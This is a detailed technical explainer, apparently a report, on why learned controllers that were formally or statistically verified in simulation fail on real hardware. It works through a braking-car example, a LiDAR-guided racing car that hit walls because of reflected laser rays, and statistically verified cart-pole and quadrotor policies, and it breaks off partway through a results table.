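# When Learned Controllers Verified in Simulation Fail on Real Hardware

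## What a closed-loop safety proof covers

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Cruise control reads a car's speed and sets the throttle. The flight controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, reads tilt and rotation and sets the speed of each motor. Engineers traditionally derived controllers by hand from the equations of motion. Many now train them, usually as neural networks, on large numbers of simulated attempts. A trained network can handle tasks for which controllers are hard to design by hand, but nobody can tell how it will behave by inspecting its thousands of parameters, and a bad command can wreck the machine or hurt someone. So before the first real run, engineers look for evidence that the controller is safe, either by proving things about a mathematical model or by running the controller at length in a simulator. Machines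 sometimes crash even when this evidence is good.

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a car, a quadrotor or a robot arm. The plant model is the set of equations, or the simulator, that represents the plant during training, testing or proof. A learned controller is a policy, which is a function from measurements to commands. Some designs add a learned correction to the output of a fixed conventional controller, and the learned part is then called a residual policy. The policy and the plant form a closed loop, in which each one's output feeds the other.

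Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the closed loop as a single function. A plant model f takes the current state x (positions, speeds, angles) and a command u, and returns the state one time step later, f(x, u). When a policy π chooses the command, the next state depends only on the current state: g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Applying g repeatedly gives every later state the model predicts. Real plants move continuously while computers work in time steps, so many models use the scheme that Yang, Zhan and colleagues describe in *Case Study* (2024), in which the network reads the state once per sampling period and the plant moves under the resulting command until the next reading.

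A proof about the network alone covers much less than a closed-loop proof. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find the centre of a Lego road in camera images from a small robot car, then tried to prove that tiny changes to the pixels would change its output only slightly. One verification tool returned "unknown" and three others stopped with errors. Another could only show that the output lay between pixel 1 and pixel 112 of a 112-pixel image, which is the full range. Even a successful proof would not have covered the car's behaviour. A steering error of two pixels may cancel out at the next time step or build up until the car leaves the road, and only an analysis of the whole loop can determine which.

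The work usually follows the order that Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues used in *Case Study* (2019) with a small autonomous racing car. They modelled how the car moves and what its laser scanner measures. They trained networks on that model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands and adjusts the network towards those that earn more reward. They then tried to prove that the network-driven car stays safe in the model, and finally they ran the real car. Running a simulation-trained policy on hardware with no further training is called zero-shot transfer, and the difference between behaviour in the model and on hardware is the sim-to-real gap.

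Training fits the policy to the model, including its errors, and verification then checks the policy against the same model. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the model is accurate.

### Computing a reachable set

Many closed-loop safety proofs use the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states. If that set contains no unsafe states over some period, the loop is safe for that period. In general, tools cannot compute the exact set for a neural controller, so they compute a larger one that is guaranteed to contain it.

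A tool of this kind starts with a box that sets a lower and an upper limit on each component of the starting state. It passes the box through the network layer by layer. Each layer computes weighted sums, which are easy to bound, and then applies a simple curved or kinked function, which the tool bounds with one straight line below and one above. This gives limits on the command. The tool then uses the plant model to turn the limits on state and command into limits on the next state. These become the new starting box, and the tool repeats the procedure to the end of the time span, checking at every step whether the box overlaps the unsafe region.

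A toy example shows where the slack comes from. The next state is x + 0.5u and the policy is u = −x, so states between 1 and 2 go to states between 0.5 and 1. A tool that stores only boxes finds that u lies between −2 and −1 and has to allow every combination of x and u, so its next box runs from 1 − 1 = 0 to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If states below 0.2 are unsafe, the proof fails even though the loop is safe. Splitting the starting box at 1.5 and treating the halves separately narrows the result to between 0.25 and 1.25, which is enough for the proof. Keeping the relation between x and u as a formula gives the exact range, 0.5 to 1.

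Working tools use both remedies. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes "concrete" from "symbolic" reachability. Concrete reachability passes boxes from step to step. Symbolic reachability carries forward bounds that are linear in the starting state and disturbances, which keeps the correlations that boxes lose. The verifier Li and colleagues describe splits boxes and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

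The computed reachable set is still somewhat larger than the true one, and the overestimate tends to grow with the time span. Yang and colleagues had a simulated wheeled robot recompute its reachable set as it drove and switch to a backup controller whenever the set touched an obstacle. When they lengthened the look-ahead from 10 steps to 30, the backup controller's share of the time rose from 27% to 32%. Some of that increase came from detecting real obstacles earlier, and some probably came from looser sets. Because of this overestimate, a verifier can return "unknown" as well as "verified" or "falsified", and "unknown" does not mean the controller has been shown to be dangerous.

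### Three grades of assurance

A formally verified controller comes with a proof that the controller and the plant model, running in closed loop, satisfy a stated property from every starting state in a stated set. Ivanov and colleagues' proof for the racing car shows only that, for the first seven seconds of driving, the modeled car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall if it starts anywhere in a 20 cm band in the middle of a hallway. A proof accounts for gusts, sensor noise and other disturbances only as far as the model includes them, typically as a range of permitted values.

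Other proof techniques remove the time limit. One uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step of the loop. Li and colleagues check these conditions over a whole region of states at once. If they hold, the state in the model settles towards the target however long the loop runs.

Statistical verification bounds the probability of a violation instead of proving safety from every starting state. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, apply it to a quadrotor and to a cart-pole, a cart on a rail that has to keep a pole upright. They simulate the loop many times for a fixed number of steps, each time with a random starting state from a stated region and a random sequence of disturbances. If a run fails, they add the failure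 to the training data and restart the check from scratch. After a long enough series of runs without a violation, they can state with 99% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 1%.

That claim is weaker than a formal proof. A policy that failed ten runs in every thousand would satisfy it, and those failures could all come from one small corner of the starting region where the policy always fails. The probability applies only to starting states and disturbances drawn the way the simulation drew them, so it does not guarantee a 1% failure rate for a real machine that usually operates in that corner. The method's advantage is that it needs only a working simulator and places no limits on the size or structure of the network.

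A policy is validated in simulation when its developers have tested it in simulated runs without a stated guarantee. The tests may be extensive, and may include a second, more detailed simulator, but they cover only the starting states, time spans and disturbances the developers tried. Some testers go further and search deliberately for a failure, an approach called falsification, though the search may miss failures that exist. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that falsification scales better than proof and needs fewer assumptions but does not give the same guarantees.

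Curcio and colleagues also trained policies with four variants of a standard reinforcement-learning method. All four reached similar total rewards by the end of training, which is often taken as a sign of success. Random sampling over the starting region then put their probability of breaking a safety limit at between 2.6% and 13.7% on the cart-pole and between 5.3% and 47.6% on the quadrotor. These policies were baselines for the group's own method, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a 47.6% failure rate after the learning curve has converged is hard to attribute to tuning alone.

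### A braking car, worked through

Suppose a small car drives at 5 m/s when its sensor picks up an obstacle 1.7 m ahead, and its policy responds with full braking. In the plant model, the friction coefficient μ between tyres and floor is 0.9 and braking starts the instant the obstacle appears. Friction can slow the car by at most μg, with g = 9.81 m/s², so a car at speed v stops after v²/(2μg). At 5 m/s, that is 25/(2 × 0.9 × 9.81), or about 1.42 m. A slower car stops in a shorter distance, so the result holds for every starting speed up to 5 m/s. The reachable set ends 28 cm short of the obstacle, so the car is formally verified not to hit it in this model.

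On a dusty floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the real car's braking distance becomes about 2.12 m. Latency, the delay between a measurement and the moment the resulting command acts on the plant, adds to this distance. If it is 100 ms, the car travels another 0.5 m before it starts braking. The car then needs 2.62 m to stop but has only 1.7 m, so it hits the obstacle at roughly 3.3 m/s, even though every line of the proof is still correct.

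Either flaw would have sufficed alone. With good friction and the 100 ms delay, the car needs 1.92 m.

A guarantee like this is a model-relative proof. Its conclusion holds for the plant model. It carries over to the real plant only under model adequacy, the condition that the model covers the plant's behaviour closely enough for the proved property to still hold. For the braking car, the condition is friction of at least 0.75 with no delay, or a delay of at most 57 ms with friction at 0.9. For a quadrotor with flexing propellers and a draining battery, nobody can write the condition down so neatly, and engineers often find out which part of it failed only after a crash.

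The remedy is to prove safety for a wider range of conditions. If the model allows any friction down to 0.6 and any delay up to 100 ms, the proof fails at 5 m/s but succeeds up to about 3.9 m/s, so the wider guarantee requires driving about a fifth slower. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, did something similar for a neural controller on a simulated highway. They proved that the car never collides within a single lane, with no time limit and with varying reaction time and brake force. They also found numerous counterexamples, and discovered that the written specification they started from disagreed with the simulator supplied with it, although both modeled the same car.

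### The usual attempts to close the gap

Most developers instead try to make the policy tolerant during training. In domain randomization, they vary the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, from run to run so that the policy has to work across a range of plants. Curcio and colleagues note that too broad a range can include situations no policy could handle, which impairs training.

Training in simulation also commonly includes added noise. The same group multiplied each simulated sensor reading by a random factor with a spread of 5% and added a random amount to each command, with a spread of 1% of the actuator's range. Released 10 cm from its target, the real cart-pole settled after 58 control steps under the policy trained with noise and after 770 under the one trained without it.

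Noise that averages to zero does little to prepare a policy for a constant error, though. For the braking car, jitter around a friction of 0.9 gives the policy little practice with a floor where friction is always 0.6. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* that the real-world guarantees for their own statistically verified policies depend on the fidelity of the simulation. Neither technique changes what a proof covers unless the checked model includes the same variations.

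A few groups measure the gap and add it to the model. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, but not the difference between that simulator and the real machine. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) extends to hardware and checks controllers against a model that includes a measured uncertainty. The demonstrations, on a testbed of small robots and on a four-legged robot, all succeeded, as verified controllers often do.

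### Which reports count as cases

In what follows, a case must have a learned controller, an earlier positive result for that controller on a model, and a recorded misbehaviour on hardware, such as a crash, an oscillation or a broken limit. Several of the works above lack at least one of these. Yang and colleagues' robot ran only in simulation. The Lego-road network never got a positive result on a model. Curcio and colleagues also flew a linear controller with a mathematical certificate, which failed on the real quadrotor with a large fan blowing at it. That controller came from an optimization over a simplified model rather than from training.

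The racing car and the statistically verified cart-pole and quadrotor policies fully meet the definition. Reports on racing quadrotors, on cars compared between simulator and track, and on robot arms and hands often meet it only partly. Their earlier result is usually a set of simulated runs with no guarantee. Where the hardware only ran a slower lap or had a lower success rate and nothing broke, the misbehaviour is a matter of degree. These reports are still worth including because they isolate physical effects, though they start from weaker evidence of safety.

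## A formally verified racing car that hit real walls

Ivanov and colleagues proved ten neural controllers safe for a small racing car, but the real car then hit walls under some of them. They released a preprint in October 2019 and presented a revised version in April 2020 at HSCC, a conference on control and verification. Verification tools have improved since, so the study's findings about how large a network a tool can handle are out of date. Its hardware runs are still informative because the group tested twelve controllers trained for the same task on the car, ten with a proof and two without, and published the outcome for each.

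### The modeled car and hallway

The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale vehicle from an autonomous racing competition. It must drive down a hallway and take a right-angle turn. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), a later simulation study of the same task, gives the hallway's width as 1.5 m. The throttle stays constant, and the network controls only the steering, by up to 15 degrees either way.

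For the car's motion, the group used a kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one steered wheel and the two rear wheels into another, and it assumes that the wheels roll without skidding. With v for speed, θ for heading, δ for steering angle and u for throttle, the equations for speed and heading are:

dv/dt = 1.633 × (0.2 × (u − 4) − v)

dθ/dt = v × tan δ / 0.45

The group measured the constants on the car, and 0.45 m is the distance between the axles. At a constant throttle of u = 16, the speed levels off at 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 m/s, a slow jog.

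This model usually includes a slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. The group set it to zero because most verification tools cannot handle the arctangent in its formula. With the study's own constants, the slip angle would be about 7.6 degrees at full steering. That is not negligible in theory, but the group reports that omitting it made no significant difference to how well the model predicted the car's motion.

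The network's only input comes from a LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser rays and measures the distance to the first obstacle in each direction. The scanner on this car returns 1,081 rays, and the twelve controllers used 21 of them to keep the proof manageable. In the model, a ray that leaves the car at an angle φ from the perpendicular to a wall at distance d gives a reading of exactly d/cos φ. If there is nothing within 5 m, the reading is 5 m.

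Even this ideal scanner makes verification awkward, because a small uncertainty about the car's heading can become a large uncertainty about the network's input. From the middle of a 1.5 m hallway, a ray 20 degrees off the perpendicular to the wall measures 0.80 m, and turning the car by one degree changes that reading by about half a centimetre. A ray 80 degrees off measures 4.3 m, and the same turn changes the reading by nearly half a metre.

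The network reads a new scan ten times a second. At full speed the car travels 24 cm between readings.

### The proof, slice by slice

The group trained the controllers with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. DDPG trains a steering network together with a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a command. TD3 is a later variant with two critics, which makes training more stable. The reward penalized sharp steering on the straights, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify. With each algorithm, the group trained six networks with two hidden layers, three with 64 neurons per layer and three with 128.

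The property to prove was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm band, would keep a clearance of 0.3 m for seven seconds. Seven seconds is 70 readings, enough for the car to take the turn and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway.

The group did the proof with its own verifier, Verisig, which converts the network into a hybrid system, one that mixes continuous change with discrete switches. The conversion works because the networks use the function tanh, whose slope is 1 − tanh², so each neuron's output solves a simple differential equation. Verisig combines the converted network with the equations for the car and the scanner, and a second tool, Flow*, computes the reachable set of the combined system. Flow* represents sets as polynomials with an error interval instead of plain boxes.

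Near the turn, a ray might hit either of two walls, depending on where the car is. The proof has to follow each possibility as a separate path. Proofs for the verified 21-ray controllers had between 1.3 and 3 paths on average. Analyzing the network took only 8% to 20% of the computing time, and the rest went to the car and the scanner.

Verisig could not handle the whole 20 cm range of starting positions at once, so the group cut it into 40 slices of 0.5 cm and verified each separately. If that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm, and they gave up on a controller after ten hours at the smallest width. In the published version, seven controllers passed with 0.5 cm slices, three needed 0.2 cm slices, and two never passed.

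How narrow the slices must be depends on how strongly the loop magnifies small differences. Suppose the spread of possible positions, including the tool's own overestimate, grows by 5% per reading. After 70 readings, a slice 0.5 cm wide has grown to about 15 cm, and one 0.2 cm wide to about 6 cm. The narrower slice might stay clear of the 0.3 m margin where the wider one does not. A controller that reacts sharply to small changes in its input makes the spread grow faster, so it needs narrower slices. The group saw this in simulation, where two networks that were hard to verify drove very different paths from nearly identical starts, while two that had passed at 0.5 cm did not.

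A proof in 0.2 cm slices is as valid as one in 0.5 cm slices, since both cover the whole band. But the slice width, which verification produces anyway, gives some indication of how sensitive the network is.

The method reached its limit at about 40 rays. One controller with 41 rays passed in 98 of its 100 slices, and the group stopped verifying the other two slices after 24 hours. None of the 61-ray controllers passed.

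### 240 runs in two hallways

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modeled one, but the main difference was its reflective surfaces. When a laser ray hits such a surface at the wrong angle, it bounces away instead of returning to the scanner, and the scanner records open space in that direction. The group ran the car in the hallway both with most of the reflective surfaces covered and with the hallway unchanged. Each controller drove ten seven-second runs in each setup, for a total of 240 runs.

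A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The proved property was stricter and required the modeled car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. A real run that missed the wall by 5 cm would count as safe despite breaking this property, so the results overstate how well the controllers satisfied it.

| Algorithm and layer size | Controller | Slice width in the published proof | Slice width in the preprint | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
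|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 0.2 cm | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 0.2 cm | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG, 64 | 3 | no proof | no proof | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 | 1 | 0.2 cm | no proof | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 | 2 | 0.2 cm | no proof | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG, 128 | 3 | no proof | no proof | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3, 64 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
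| TD3, 64 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| TD3, 128 | 3 | 0.5 cm | no proof | 9/10 | 9/10 |

Of the 120 runs in each condition, 109 were safe with the surfaces covered and 72 with them uncovered. These totals and the other sums below are calculated from the published outcomes. The first controller in the table had a complete proof in both versions of the study, but it crashed in all ten of its runs in the uncovered hallway.

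Uncovering the surfaces affected the DDPG controllers much more than the TD3 controllers. The DDPG controllers fell from 54 safe runs out of 60 to 22, while the TD3 controllers fell from 55 to 50. Four of those five lost TD3 runs belong to a single controller whose result is in doubt. In the published table, the second 128-neuron TD3 controller has 5 safe runs out of 10 in the uncovered hallway, but in the preprint of Ivanov and colleagues it has 9. The published paper does not explain the change. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which reused recordings from these experiments, also lists that controller as safe 90% of the time. This report uses the published figures, which give a total of 72 safe runs out of 120 in the uncovered hallway. With the preprint's figure, the total would be 76.

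The two versions also differ in which controllers they list as having a proof, with seven in the preprint and ten in the published version. The verification times for the larger TD3 networks also changed, from about an hour per slice to about six hours for one of them, so the group evidently redid at least part of the verification. The other eleven hardware results for the uncovered hallway are identical in the two versions.

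### How good is the diagnosis?

Ivanov and colleagues blame the scanner model for the crashes. They parked the car at a known position, took scans and compared them with the model. Over 90% of the rays that had not been reflected were within 5 cm of the predicted distance. The researchers suspect that the larger errors came from mistakes in measuring the car's orientation. So the model's geometry was about right, but it did not account for reflected rays.

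Covering the reflective surfaces gave the best evidence that LiDAR faults caused most of the crashes. Crashes fell from 48 to 11, while the car, the networks and the hallway's dimensions stayed the same. An error in the motion model, such as the missing slip angle or an unmodeled steering delay, would have been present with or without the covering, so it could explain some of the 11 remaining crashes but hardly the other 37. The group attributes the remaining crashes to LiDAR faults too, since they could not cover every reflective surface, and they show a faulty scan from one of those crashes. They did not test the steering delay or the motion model separately on those runs, so this part of the diagnosis is less certain.

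The group also put the fault into the simulator. They made five randomly chosen rays go missing around the turn, a pattern similar to one they had recorded before a real crash, and re-ran four of the controllers:

| Controller | Safe in simulation with five rays missing | Safe on the real car, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, controller 1 | 24% | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 128, controller 2 | 51% | 4/10 |
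| TD3, 64, controller 1 | 75% | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128, controller 1 | 83% | 9/10 |

All four controllers had proofs in the published version. With the simulated fault, they rank in the same order as they did in the real hallway, apart from the tie at the top. The percentages match less well, but ten runs per controller are too few to estimate a percentage precisely. A controller that was safe in 24% of runs would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

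The proof's reachable set covers every scan the ideal hallway can generate from every permitted start. A reflected ray produces a scan outside this set, in which a wall 0.8 m away reads as 5 m while neighboring rays still read correctly. The proof therefore does not constrain the network's response, and a network trained to steer clear of nearby walls may well steer towards the apparent gap.

The group tried to fix the problem by varying the starting conditions and adding measurement noise during training, but neither change produced a controller that could cope with missing rays. A reflection can shift a reading by several metres, far more than ordinary noise does. They suggested networks with memory, which could use earlier scans to detect that a wall was missing from the current one, and left that for later work.

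### Did the proofs predict anything?

In the covered hallway, the ten controllers with a proof were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two without one were safe in 19 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude from these runs that "the verification result is strongly correlated with safe performance", because only about 10% were unsafe and the crashes were spread evenly across the networks. But a correlation would require the controllers with a proof to be safer than those without, and they were not.

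The covered runs suggest that a controller trained and verified on an accurate model will usually work when real conditions are close to that model. But training on the model seems to have been enough for this, even without the proof. The two controllers without a proof may also have been safe in the model.

In the uncovered hallway, the difference depends on which version of the verification results one uses. Both columns below use the published hardware outcomes.

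| Result of verification | Safe runs, uncovered, grouped by the published proofs | Safe runs, uncovered, grouped by the preprint's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in 0.5 cm slices | 52/70 | 41/50 |
| Proved in 0.2 cm slices | 12/30 | 2/20 |
| All proved controllers | 64/100 | 43/70 |
| No proof | 8/20 | 29/50 |

When the controllers are grouped by the published proofs, the verified ones were safe in 64% of runs and the unverified ones in 40%. But the unverified group has only two networks, one of which was safe in 8 of 10 runs and the other in none. When they are grouped by the preprint, the figures are 61% and 58%. Neither comparison is good evidence that a proof made a crash less likely in this hallway.

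Slice width looks more promising, but the pattern is weaker in the published grouping than in the preprint's. In the preprint's grouping, controllers that passed in wide slices were safe in 82% of runs, and those that needed narrow slices were safe in 10%. In the published grouping, the rates are 74% and 40%, and controllers with no proof at all were also safe in 40% of runs. A link between slice width and safety is plausible because a network that reacts strongly to small changes in its input should react even more strongly to a missing ray.

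The more serious problem is that slice width and training algorithm are almost completely confounded. In the published version, all six TD3 controllers passed verification with 0.5 cm slices, but only one of the six DDPG controllers did. That one was safe in 2 of 10 runs, while the three DDPG controllers that needed 0.2 cm slices were safe in 12 of 30, so the wider slice did no better within DDPG. The TD3 controllers allow no such comparison because they all passed at the same width. TD3 may produce steadier networks that are both easier to verify and less sensitive to missing rays, or slice width may reflect a network's sensitivity regardless of algorithm. The data fit both explanations, and separating them would take a larger set of networks trained with one algorithm and verified at a range of slice widths. Until someone does that, needing unusually narrow slices is a reason to run fault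 tests before a controller's first drive, but passing with wide slices is not a reason to skip them.

Later theory helps explain why the proofs gave so little guidance here. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) scores each run by how close it came to breaking the safety rule. If the real car's path always stays within Δ of the modeled path, the real score can be worse than the modeled one by at most Δ. For example, if Δ is 0.1 m, a car that keeps 0.3 m from the walls in the model keeps at least 0.2 m in reality. By the same argument, a ranking of controllers is guaranteed to carry over to the real machine if the better controller's lead in the model is at least 2Δ. With the surfaces covered, Δ was presumably small for most runs. But a reflected ray can send the car across the hallway, which makes Δ larger than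 any lead a controller could have in a hallway 1.5 m wide, so the ranking guarantee no longer applies.

### Proofs that include missing rays

The obvious fix is to add missing rays to the model and verify it again, but doing this naively takes a lot of computation. If any five or fewer of the 21 rays could vanish at any reading, each of the 70 steps would have nearly 28,000 combinations, while Verisig already had difficulty verifying a handful of paths.

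Waite and colleagues, including Ivanov, found a less demanding approach, which was to learn which rays go missing in practice. They took 115 recorded runs from the original experiments, estimated the car's position at each moment, and computed the ideal scan from that position. They marked a ray as faulty if its real reading differed too much from the ideal. A network then learned to predict which rays would be faulty from the car's position and heading, and the model set those rays to the maximum reading. They also trained a denoiser, a small network that turns a faulty scan into an approximately ideal one before the controller receives it.

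To check the learned faults, Waite and colleagues simulated four of the original controllers without the denoiser and compared the results with the real runs. With the version of the fault model they later used in the proof, the simulated cars were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of runs, and the real cars in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0%. The first three match well, but the gap for the fourth resembles the 24% against 0 of 10 in the earlier fault simulation. Either gap alone could be chance over ten runs, but together they suggest that real reflections are somewhat harsher than both simulated versions. The fault model was also trained on all 115 runs, with none held back for testing, so even the good matches are not fully independent tests. Waite and colleagues describe all four controllers as previously verified, but the original study's published table lists two of them as having no proof.

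With the learned faults and the denoiser in the loop, Verisig proved that one TD3 controller takes the turn safely from anywhere in the 20 cm band. The proof split the starting band into 8,236 pieces, compared with 40 in the original. Each piece took three hours on average, so running them one after another would have taken about 2.8 years. The result covers reflections like those in the recordings, which all come from one building. Waite and colleagues left running the verified car on hardware to future work.

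Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, replaced the learned fault model with a statistical bound on error. In their version of the car, a neural network and a filter estimate the car's heading and position relative to a reference path from 21 rays, and a simple fixed rule steers. They simulated 4,000 runs, used half of them to bound the estimation error in each part of the hallway, and ran Verisig with any error up to that bound allowed. The bounds were largest near the corner, where the estimates were worst. In most configurations, the reachable set stayed more than 20 cm from the walls for 50 steps (five seconds), with 95% confidence.

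The guarantee would need recalibrating on real scans before it covered a reflective hallway. The approach makes that easier than before, because someone with enough real runs could measure the errors without explaining them. The drawbacks are that the steering is no longer learned and the guarantee is no longer absolute.

Another follow-up, *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021), removed the seven-second limit by proving safety for each of five kinds of track segment and for the transitions between them, so the result holds for any sequence of these segments. The proof applies to a simulation model of the car. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also splits the track into segments and uses a neural network to estimate the car's state from simulated LiDAR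 scans.

Missing rays have also become a standard stress test. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* tests whether a monitor running alongside a 64-neuron DDPG controller from the original study can warn of danger when three or five rays are removed in simulation. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) tests racing controllers under LiDAR faults, also only in simulation, and doesn't try to verify them. Nobody seems to have published a hardware test of a controller verified against reflected rays.

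## Quadrotor and cart-pole policies that passed statistical verification and failed on hardware

Statistical verification depends on its simulator as much as the racing car's proofs depended on their scanner model. A group at Sapienza University of Rome and the Technical University of Munich tested policies verified this way on real machines twice in 2026. In August, Curcio and colleagues reported that their verified policies controlled a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, even with a large fan blowing at them. In October, Cao and colleagues applied the same method to another set of policies. Some worked, but others kept the cart-pole swinging, and one kind crashed the quadrotor at both control rates the group tried.

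The two papers use the same cart-pole and quadrotor. The cart-pole is a laboratory rig. Its cart must stay within 0.35 m of its target on a rail, and its pole must stay within 0.8 rad (46 degrees) of upright. The quadrotor flies in a 4 × 4 × 2.5 m cage. Its policy sets the thrust of each rotor directly and must keep the speed below 5 m/s and the rotation below 2 rad/s about each axis.

### How the policies are trained and checked

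*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) developed the core of the method and tested it only in simulation. The later papers add a first step, which finds a region of starting states that a controller can probably handle. This step uses a rough linear model of the machine, in which the next state is As + Ba, a weighted sum of the current state s and the command a. The calculation ignores a leftover term that covers nonlinear motion, model errors and outside disturbances.

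A standard optimization then finds a linear controller, a = Fs, and a Lyapunov function, V(s) = sᵀPs. The states with V(s) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, in four dimensions for the cart-pole and twelve for the quadrotor, which the optimization keeps inside the safety limits. Since V only decreases, a system that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it. This certifies that the linear controller is safe, but only for the linear model.

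The neural policy trains on a nonlinear physics simulator, which is a much better plant model. Training alternates between a search and a check.

The search is an evolution strategy. The program makes pairs of copies of the network, adds a random change to the weights of one copy in each pair and the exact opposite change to the other, and simulates them all. Each copy's score is its total reward in a run, called the return, minus penalties for breaking safety limits. If one change scores 450 and its opposite scores 430, the program moves the weights a little in the direction of the first change. It adds up these moves over all the pairs, then repeats the process. A scenario is a starting state plus a sequence of random disturbances, and to save time the program scores the copies only on the scenarios that the current policy handles worst.

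Once the policy handles every scenario in its training set, the random check begins. A run fails if it breaks a safety limit or earns a return below a promised minimum. If the policy fails the check, the search adds the failures, called counterexamples, to the training set and resumes with smaller steps.

When a policy passes, the program stretches the ellipsoid along one axis, adapts the policy to the larger region and checks it again. If it cannot find a policy that passes, it returns to the last one that did and stops stretching that axis. Training ends when no axis can grow further. Training took Curcio and colleagues about two hours for the cart-pole and between 14 and 32 hours for the quadrotor, on up to 1,000 processor cores.

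The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. Nearly all of the difference between these factors comes from the number of dimensions, which is 4 for the cart-pole and 12 for the quadrotor. If the factors compare volumes, which the method tries to maximize, both correspond to an ellipsoid about 57% longer along each axis on average, because 1.57⁴ is about 6.1 and 1.57¹² is about 224. The certified regions also have a mathematical proof, while up to 1% of runs may fail in the larger regions.

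### How many clean runs the guarantee needs

Both papers require a violation rate of at most 1% at 99% confidence, and also count a run as a violation if it earns less than the promised return. They call this formal verification, although it is only statistical.

A formula from zero-failure testing shows roughly how much evidence such a claim requires. Suppose the true probability of a violation is 1%. One random run is then clean with probability 0.99, and n independent runs are all clean with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 1% at n = 459. So if 459 random runs are all clean, either the violation probability is below 1% or the tester has had luck that comes less than once in a hundred tries. In general,

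n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

where ε is the permitted probability of a violation and 1 − δ is the confidence. Lowering ε to 0.1% would raise the requirement to 4,603 clean runs. Engineers have long demonstrated the reliability of mechanical and electrical parts in this way, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes, usually on the assumption that every run has the same chance of failing.

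The figure of 459 is only an illustration, because the group uses a sequential scheme, which determines during sampling when to stop. The checking algorithm comes from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems with Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025). Checking the tally after every run and stopping as soon as it looks good increases the chance that the good result is due to luck. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) lists two common sequential stopping rules as unsound. Both hardware papers cite an alternative with rigorous error bounds from *Sequential schemes for frequentist estimation of properties in statistical model checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017).

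At the same 1% settings, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci needed well over 1,000 consecutive runs without a violation. The extra runs are useful because the training loop may check many policies before one passes, and each check gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. A policy that violates the limits in 1% of runs passes a 459-run check about once in 100 attempts, but a 1,000-run check only about once in 23,000.

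The check is also demanding by the standards of the field. When the same three researchers applied its safety part to 25 published policies for simulated walking robots, only six passed. In the hardware papers, most random starts are difficult because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ellipsoid lies near its surface. In twelve dimensions, about 72% of the starting states fall in the outer tenth of the radius. So a careless check in simulation is unlikely to be the reason a policy with this certificate fails on hardware.

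### The August runs on hardware

Curcio and colleagues tested three controllers on the real machines: the linear controller with the mathematical certificate, a neural policy trained without noise, and one trained with noise on its sensor readings and commands. They released the cart from three distances, with the fan off and then on. Each run lasted 20 seconds, or 1,000 control steps at 50 steps per second.

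| Start and conditions | Linear controller: steps to settle | Policy trained without noise | Policy trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m, fan off | 953 | 770 | 58 |
| 0.20 m, fan off | 1,000 | 699 | 72 |
| 0.28 m, fan off | 967 | 941 | 85 |
| 0.10 m, fan on | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m, fan on | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m, fan on | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

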